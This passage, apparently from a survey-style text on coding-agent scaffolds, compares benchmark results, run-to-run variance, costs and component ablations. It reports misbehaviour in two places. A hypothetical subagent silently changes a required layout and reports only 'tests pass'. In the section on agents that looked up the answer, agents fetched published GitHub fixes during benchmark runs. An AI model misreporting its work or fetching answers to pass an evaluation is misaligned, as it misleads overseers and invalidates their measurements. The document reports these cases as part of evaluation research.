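The compiler agents worked as equals, but in many scaffolds a main agent can start subagents. Rombaut describes how delegation emerged as an ordinary tool. As with the search subagents described earlier, the main agent sends a written request and receives only the subagent's final message, as a tool result. The subagent usually doesn't see the main conversation.

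Information can be lost both when the main agent assigns a task and when the subagent reports back. Suppose the user wants the duration library's help text to keep its current layout because another program reads it. If the main agent asks a subagent only to "add days and weeks to the help text", the subagent doesn't receive this requirement. It might then change the layout and reply "Help text updated; tests pass" without mentioning the layout change or which tests it ran. The main agent can inspect the new text, but it doesn't have access to the failed attempts or the reasons behind the change. Such losses were common in the hand-off experiments described earlier, by Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues on searching and by Pan and colleagues on repair.

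Shared files reduce the problem because an agent can read the original text instead of relying on another agent's summary. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the three-agent scaffold also resends the planner's specification to the builder and the evaluator at regular intervals. Claude Code's newer "agent teams" let agents message one another directly, without passing everything through a main agent.

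Each subagent also has to learn about the project again. Carlini found that new sessions spent considerable time on this, so he told the agents to maintain detailed documentation and progress files. A scaffold can offset some of the cost by giving simpler work to a cheaper model. Searching is safer to delegate in parallel than editing, because agents that only read files can't overwrite each other's work.

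### One agent or several for the same money

The game-maker comparison doesn't show that three agents are better than one for the same money. The three-agent version cost $200, enough for 22 runs of the single agent. A fairer test would give one agent the same budget, the planner's specification and a browser for testing its work. The compiler project had no single-agent comparison.

Pan and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, was better controlled. Adding a separate verifying agent did not clearly raise the resolve rate, and neither did starting extra agents when useful, even though both versions had the advantage of more agent calls. However, most SWE-bench tasks fit within one context window, so these results may not apply to projects that take days.

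Testing agents properly on long projects is expensive. Gorinova and colleagues note that a single task can take hours but yields very little information, because the benchmark records only whether the final result passed. They describe FrontierSWE as a benchmark for extremely long tasks, but its overall score doesn't isolate the effect of a plan, a progress file or an evaluator.

SWE-bench also starts each task from code that people wrote and maintained, so an agent never has to build on its own earlier changes. Building on earlier changes caused problems in the compiler project, where new features frequently broke existing ones near the end. Carlini added automatic tests to stop new commits from breaking working code, but when he later tried to fix the compiler's remaining limitations, new features and bug fixes still often broke existing functionality.

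## The same model in different scaffolds

Switching from OpenCode to Claude Code changes every part of the scaffold at once, including the prompts, the tools, the compaction and the rule for stopping, whereas an ablation changes only one part. Several studies from 2026 measured the combined effect by running the same model in different scaffolds. Some found gaps of more than 25 percentage points, while others found that changing the scaffold makes about as much difference as running the same one again.

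### Gaps of 27 and 39 points

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares five general-purpose agent scaffolds on 350 repair tasks in eight programming languages. Each scaffold received the same task prompt and container, had an hour per task, and attempted every task once. The table gives resolve rates and the total cost of the 350 tasks.

| Scaffold | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash |
|---|---|---|
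| OpenClaw | 73.4% ($277) | 66.0% ($71) |
| Hermes | 71.1% ($331) | 62.6% ($103) |
| ZeroClaw | 70.3% ($383) | 58.3% ($49) |
| GenericAgent | 63.1% ($86) | 38.6% ($15) |
| nanobot | 60.9% ($769) | 47.4% ($133) |

With Qwen, the best and worst scaffolds were 27.4 points apart, almost as much as the 29.4 points between the best and worst of the nine models that Zheng and colleagues ran in OpenClaw. Two weak scaffolds account for most of the gap between scaffolds. The top three were within 7.7 points of one another with Qwen and 3.1 with GLM.

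The pattern is similar in a broader test. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran seven scaffolds with ten models on 274 work tasks, such as updating a repository or preparing a business report, and gave partial credit for unfinished work. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B. With that model, Goose scored 25.9 and Nanobot 34.3, while the other five scaffolds scored between 58.3 and 65.1. (Other papers cite a gap of 23.8 points across six scaffolds, which comes from an earlier version of the study.)

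Large gaps also appear outside coding. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study by Starace that compared three scaffolds, using five models, on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Starace fixed the analysis plan in advance. The scaffold changed a model's score by up to 28 points.

Vendors usually claim smaller gains. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, advertises that its own scaffold scores 2.4 points higher than Claude Code with the same model.

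### Seven models, three scaffolds and reruns

Most of these studies ran each combination of model and scaffold only once, so their results don't show how much scores vary between identical runs. Liu and Han (2026) measured this variation with reruns in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, those that would take a person at least an hour. The table shows how many tasks each run solved.

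| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 19, 20 | 17, 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 21, 23 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

(Technical faults left two of the Qwen3.8-27B runs with only 43 and 44 scored tasks.)

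No scaffold led consistently. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, a lead of 11 percentage points. In the second run, each of the three scaffolds solved 24 tasks.

Liu and Han also counted the tasks that one run solved and another did not. The median difference between two runs of the same model was 13% of the hard tasks, whether they used the same scaffold or different ones. For different models in the same scaffold, it was 26%. The files that the agents edited followed the same pattern. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of files, two runs of the same model scored 0.80 in the same scaffold and 0.79 in different scaffolds, while runs of different models scored 0.74.

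Liu and Han found no sign that each scaffold handled certain tasks best. In 12 cases, only one of two scaffolds solved a given task in each of the two rounds of runs. The same scaffold solved it both times in 5 of these cases, and in the other 7 a different scaffold solved it in each round.

Because 45 tasks can be too few to reveal a moderate difference, Liu and Han ran four of the models on the rest of SWE-bench Verified, about 445 tasks. Averaged over these models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, and an average difference of more than 2 points is unlikely given the data. For single models, a difference of more than 5 points was unlikely in eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds.

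The clearest exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. OpenCode limited each response to 32,000 tokens and stopped if the model reached the limit. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. Claude Code had a similar problem in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one attempt ended at the limit. With a higher limit in OpenCode, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, but the increase was not quite statistically significant.

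OpenCode did best with another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its solve rate on the hard tasks was 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent's over two runs, but on the larger set of tasks the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart. A result from one model or set of tasks may therefore not apply to another.

Large changes within Claude Code also had little effect. Three ordinary runs with Claude Opus 5 each solved 35 or 36 of the hard tasks. Without the file-editing tools, the agent solved 36 and 37 in two runs. Without the shell, it could not run code but still solved 34. A Claude Code release from a year earlier also solved 34 and cost 44% as much, largely because it didn't turn on extended reasoning by default.

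One limit of the study is that SWE-bench Verified has become easy for the strongest models. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 391 of the easier tasks in all three scaffolds. It solved 358 of them in every scaffold and 15 in none, so the results differed between scaffolds on only 18 tasks. Harder tasks might show larger differences between the scaffolds. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that complex scaffolds such as OpenCode can outperform mini-SWE-agent on a range of software engineering tasks.

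Results on Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark that Liu and Han cite, also suggest that the model matters more than the scaffold. Scores ranged over 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model, and over 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold.

### How much a score varies by chance

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds ten times each on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They used two settings of the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. The best and worst of ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and a typical run fell about 1.5 points from the average (the standard deviation). Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not help, because small numerical differences in the provider's computation can still change a word.

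One changed word can affect the rest of a run. In two runs on a Django task, a model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in the first and "Let me check" in the second. This led it to search a single file in the first run and a whole folder in the second. The first run put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded.

An average can stay steady while the results for individual tasks change a great deal between runs. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on SWE-bench Lite, it solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks in each run, but 32.7% in at least one run. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one setup five times on 32 tests. The agent passed 15 tests every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

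If an agent has probability p of solving a task, two runs will differ on it with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% for a task the agent solves half the time and zero for a task it always solves or always fails. The 13% that Liu and Han found could arise if the agent solved about a quarter of the tasks half the time and always solved or always failed each of the rest.

Chance also widens the gap between the best and worst of several scaffolds. If five equally good scaffolds each run once, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best and worst will be about 3.5 points apart on average. Comparing more scaffolds increases this gap.

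### How many tasks and runs a comparison needs

If two scaffolds run once on 45 tasks and differ on 13%, only about six tasks distinguish them. McNemar's test, described earlier, treats these tasks as coin tosses. If all six favor the same scaffold, then:

p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03

If two scaffolds get different results on six tasks and all six favor the same scaffold, p is 0.03, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If five favor one scaffold and one favors the other, p rises to 0.22. With only five differing tasks, p is 0.06 even if all five favor the same scaffold.

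Small experiments miss many real differences. Liu and Han calculated that with 45 tasks, a 13-point difference would be statistically significant only about half the time. With 447 tasks, the test would detect a 5.2-point difference 80% of the time.

Repeating the runs also helps. To detect a difference of δ points 80% of the time, when the standard deviation between runs is σ, each scaffold needs about this many runs:

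n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With σ = 1.5, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 2 runs per scaffold, a difference of 2 points takes 9, and a difference of 1 point takes 36. Many of the gains from individual parts of a scaffold are between 1 and 3 points, and most of the experiments that measured them used a single run.

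A single run can also produce a false positive. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set of tasks, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode were 0.2 points apart in Liu and Han's first run. In the second, OpenCode led by 3.4 points, which was statistically significant even after correcting for the number of comparisons. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

### Why some large gaps are real

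Chance can't explain a gap of 27 points on 350 tasks. If two equally good scaffolds had different results on 13% of those tasks, the standard deviation of the gap between them would be about 2 points. Part of the gap comes from how well each scaffold works with the benchmark. SWE-bench scores a patch, but a general-purpose agent normally ends with a message to the user, so researchers have to write an adapter between the agent and the benchmark.

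Zheng and colleagues tested two adapters for OpenClaw with GLM 5.1. The simpler one asked the model to write the patch as text in its final message. With this adapter, the agent resolved 19.1% of the tasks, and 69.1% of its patches could not be applied. The full adapter let the agent edit the files and then extracted the changes itself, which raised the resolve rate to 73.4%. It also prepared the workspace and used a more detailed prompt, so the patch format may not explain the whole gain, but a poor adapter can clearly lower a capable agent's score.

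The scaffold's effect also depends on the model's strength. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores tended to vary less between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B). A weak model may stop at an awkward tool or a missing instruction that a strong one can work around. Fan and colleagues saw this when their smallest model lost most of its successes without dedicated tools.

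Even strong models' results varied between scaffolds. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score in Harness-Bench, but the share of tasks it completed in full varied by 9.1 percentage points depending on the scaffold.

A small context window can also create a large gap between scaffolds. In Lewis's experiment, the gap disappeared once the window was large enough. In Liu and Han's study, mini-SWE-agent overflowed the window in 11 of 45 attempts with Qwen3.8-27B. Most of those tasks were too hard for the model anyway, since the other scaffolds solved only three of them.

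Some models trained in one scaffold do worse in others. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which such models lost up to 29 points in a different scaffold, while the original models' scores varied far less.

Bjarnason and colleagues saw a modest version of this effect. DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% in R2E-Gym, the scaffold it was trained in, and 31.4% in a minimal scaffold called nano-agent. But at temperature zero, it scored slightly higher in nano-agent.

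The same study contains one of the best-measured scaffold effects. Devstral-2 resolved an average of 63.5% of tasks in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, over ten runs in each. Given five attempts at each task in R2E-Gym at temperature zero, the model would still solve about 60% of tasks at least once, so the scaffold seems mainly to have made it less reliable. Bjarnason and colleagues did not investigate which part of the scaffold was responsible.

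### Agents that looked up the answer

A scaffold can also score well because it gives the agent access to the solution. The developers' fix for a SWE-bench task is usually on GitHub. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents with DeepSeek and Qwen models could use the web, and they fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts (71%). Agents with Claude models did so in 4 of 445.

The DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that fetched a fix succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded all of these runs. They also blocked network access instead of relying on the prompt to keep agents offline.

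Later commits in the repository can also reveal the fix, and Zheng and colleagues found such commits in some of the benchmark's containers. Removing these commits lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score on the 300 affected tasks from 84.7% to 76.7%. GPT 5.5's score fell by about a point or less.

Such leaks make comparisons between scaffolds unreliable. A scaffold with a web-search tool could beat one without it even if both were equally good at repairing code.

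### Tokens and money

Scaffolds with similar resolve rates can differ greatly in cost. The table gives the average cost per attempt in Liu and Han's study, in yuan except for Claude Opus 5.5. Where there are two values, they come from separate runs.

| Model and tasks | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard tasks | 0.97, 1.06 | 1.81, 2.09 | 0.56, 0.52 | 3.2, 4.0 |
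| HY4-Preview, hard tasks | 4.13, 3.20 | 2.86, 2.42 | 2.41, 1.63 | 1.7, 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard tasks | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, larger set | 0.148 | 0.143 | 0.147 | 1.03 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard tasks | $0.39 | $0.42 | $0.39 | 1.08 |

The differences come from the length of the preamble, the amount of history the scaffold keeps, and the number of turns. Claude Code's preamble has about 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's 800.

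With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code took 88 turns and mini-SWE-agent took 80, but their average inputs were 75,000 and 46,000 tokens. The preamble accounts for about half of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from the model's earlier reasoning, which Claude Code appears to keep in the history. OpenCode was cheapest because it had the smallest average input and took only 55 turns. The extra spending did not clearly help. Over two runs, Claude Code solved 41 of 90 tasks at 4.28 yuan per solved task, and OpenCode solved 36 at 1.36 yuan.

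A scaffold with a smaller preamble can still use more input tokens overall. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 turns and its history grew by about 1,040 tokens per turn, while Claude Code took 104 turns and its history grew by about 1,310 tokens per turn. The formula for a growing input gives a total of roughly 10.4 million tokens for mini-SWE-agent and 8.8 million for Claude Code. The growth of mini-SWE-agent's history over 37 extra turns added more tokens than its smaller preamble saved.

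Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, reported a much larger difference in token use. They ran Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands with two models on 50 terminal tasks. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. For each model, the three scaffolds' resolve rates were within 8 percentage points of one another, and nearly all of those differences could be due to chance.

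Differences in how the scaffolds count tokens may explain part of that figure. Goose's reported total is only about 750 tokens per turn, compared with 26,000 for OpenCode. An agent that resends its instructions and history every turn would normally use far more than 750. Vats and Golev say differences in token accounting are a possible cause, though they consider the overall ratio sound. Their comparison of OpenCode with OpenHands, which report tokens in the same way, gives a more believable ratio of 1.4 to 1.8.

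Vats and Golev also cite published Terminal-Bench results for Claude Opus 4.5 in two scaffolds. The model scored 57.8% in one, with 3.9 million input tokens, and 52.1% in the other, with 256.9 million.

### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

Popular scaffolds change often. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 18 releases a week for OpenCode and 12.4 for Codex. To find out whether such changes help, they ran 35 releases of Qwen Code twice each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, throughout.

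The resolve rate ranged from 23% to 39%, with no statistically significant trend, and one of the earliest releases had the highest score. Average token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. The initial input grew by 8% and the number of turns by 18%. By the same formula, these two changes would raise token use by at most about 40%, so each turn probably also added more text to the history.

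Between versions 0.1.4 and 0.1.5, for example, the developers rewrote the search tools and changed how the scaffold presents tool results. The resolve rate stayed at 26%, but token use rose by 52%. The new code had passed all the project's automated tests, which checked whether the tools worked but not how many tokens an agent used. A later update more than doubled token use, while the resolve rate rose from 26% to 33%. With 50 tasks, that increase is three or four tasks per run, which could be due to chance.

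In the experiment, frequent updates did not steadily improve this model's ability to fix bugs. But the experiment had little chance of detecting a gain of a few points, and it did not measure other benefits of updating, such as better security or a more convenient interface. Each attempt was limited to ten minutes, which could penalize slower but more thorough releases.

### When added parts interfere

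Parts that each improve a scaffold may not help when combined. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five optional parts on two benchmarks. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts to answer, an 8-billion-parameter model did worse with every addition to its best scaffold. Four of the six losses remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

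With a 70-billion-parameter model, adding parts tended to help instead, but in all six combinations of model and benchmark tested at that size, some smaller set of parts did at least as well as the full scaffold. Some parts were harmful alone but useful in combination, so a developer who adds one part at a time and keeps only the improvements can miss the best design.

These interactions still accounted for little of the total effect. A simple formula that gave each part a fixed value explained 91.6% of the variation in scores. Access to tools provided about 70% of the benefit, while planning had a negative effect. Question answering is also quite different from repairing a repository, where the agent has to keep track of its own changes.

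*Beyond the Model* tested how adding each part separately to a small scaffold changed its score on ProgramBench, a software engineering benchmark. The table shows these changes in percentage points.

| Added part | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated tools | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Subagents designed for the task | +5.9 | +4.5 |

Planning and skills gave smaller gains that depended on the model. Compaction and general-purpose subagents lowered the scores of both models. The contrast between the two kinds of subagent suggests that delegation helps more when each subagent has a clearly defined job.

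### Scaffolds tuned by automatic search

Since the best combination depends on the model and the task, some researchers use software to search for it. *Harness^2* (2026) describes a system that automatically improves a scaffold's prompts, skills and scripts. The system started with OpenCode running Gemini 3.5 Flash and was tested on WorkBuddy-Bench, which covers coding, web and office tasks. The average score rose from 72.4 to 80.8, and the coding score from 73.4 to 80.8.

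To find out which changes mattered, the researchers removed each group of changes from the improved scaffold. On the coding tasks, removing the skills lowered the score by 3.6 points, the prompt changes by 2.0 and the scripts by 1.5. The losses add up to 7.1 points, close to the total gain of 7.4, so the three groups seem to have helped mostly independently. On office tasks, removing the scripts lowered the score by 7.4 points and removing the prompt changes by only 0.3, so which changes helped most depended on the type of work.

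A search can also select a scaffold that scored well by luck. Suppose it tries 20 equally good versions once each, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The winner will score about 2.8 points above its true average. Running the winner again on the same tasks removes this advantage. However, the search may also have adapted the scaffold to those tasks, and only a test on new tasks can reveal that.

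Yao and colleagues ran such a test with a very simple search. They used some Harness-Bench tasks to choose the best of the seven existing scaffolds for each model, then tested the choices on the remaining tasks. Compared with using one scaffold for every model, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points but changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points. The repository guidance that Shepard and Albrecht tuned on invented bugs also helped on real tasks, though they tested only one small model.

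Gains may be less likely to carry over to a new model. The Terminal-Bench scaffold developed with Claude Opus 4.6, described earlier, worked poorly with GPT-5.4-mini. In Liu and Han's study, a much simpler change, turning off Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's reasoning, lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but made no clear difference in Claude Code or OpenCode.
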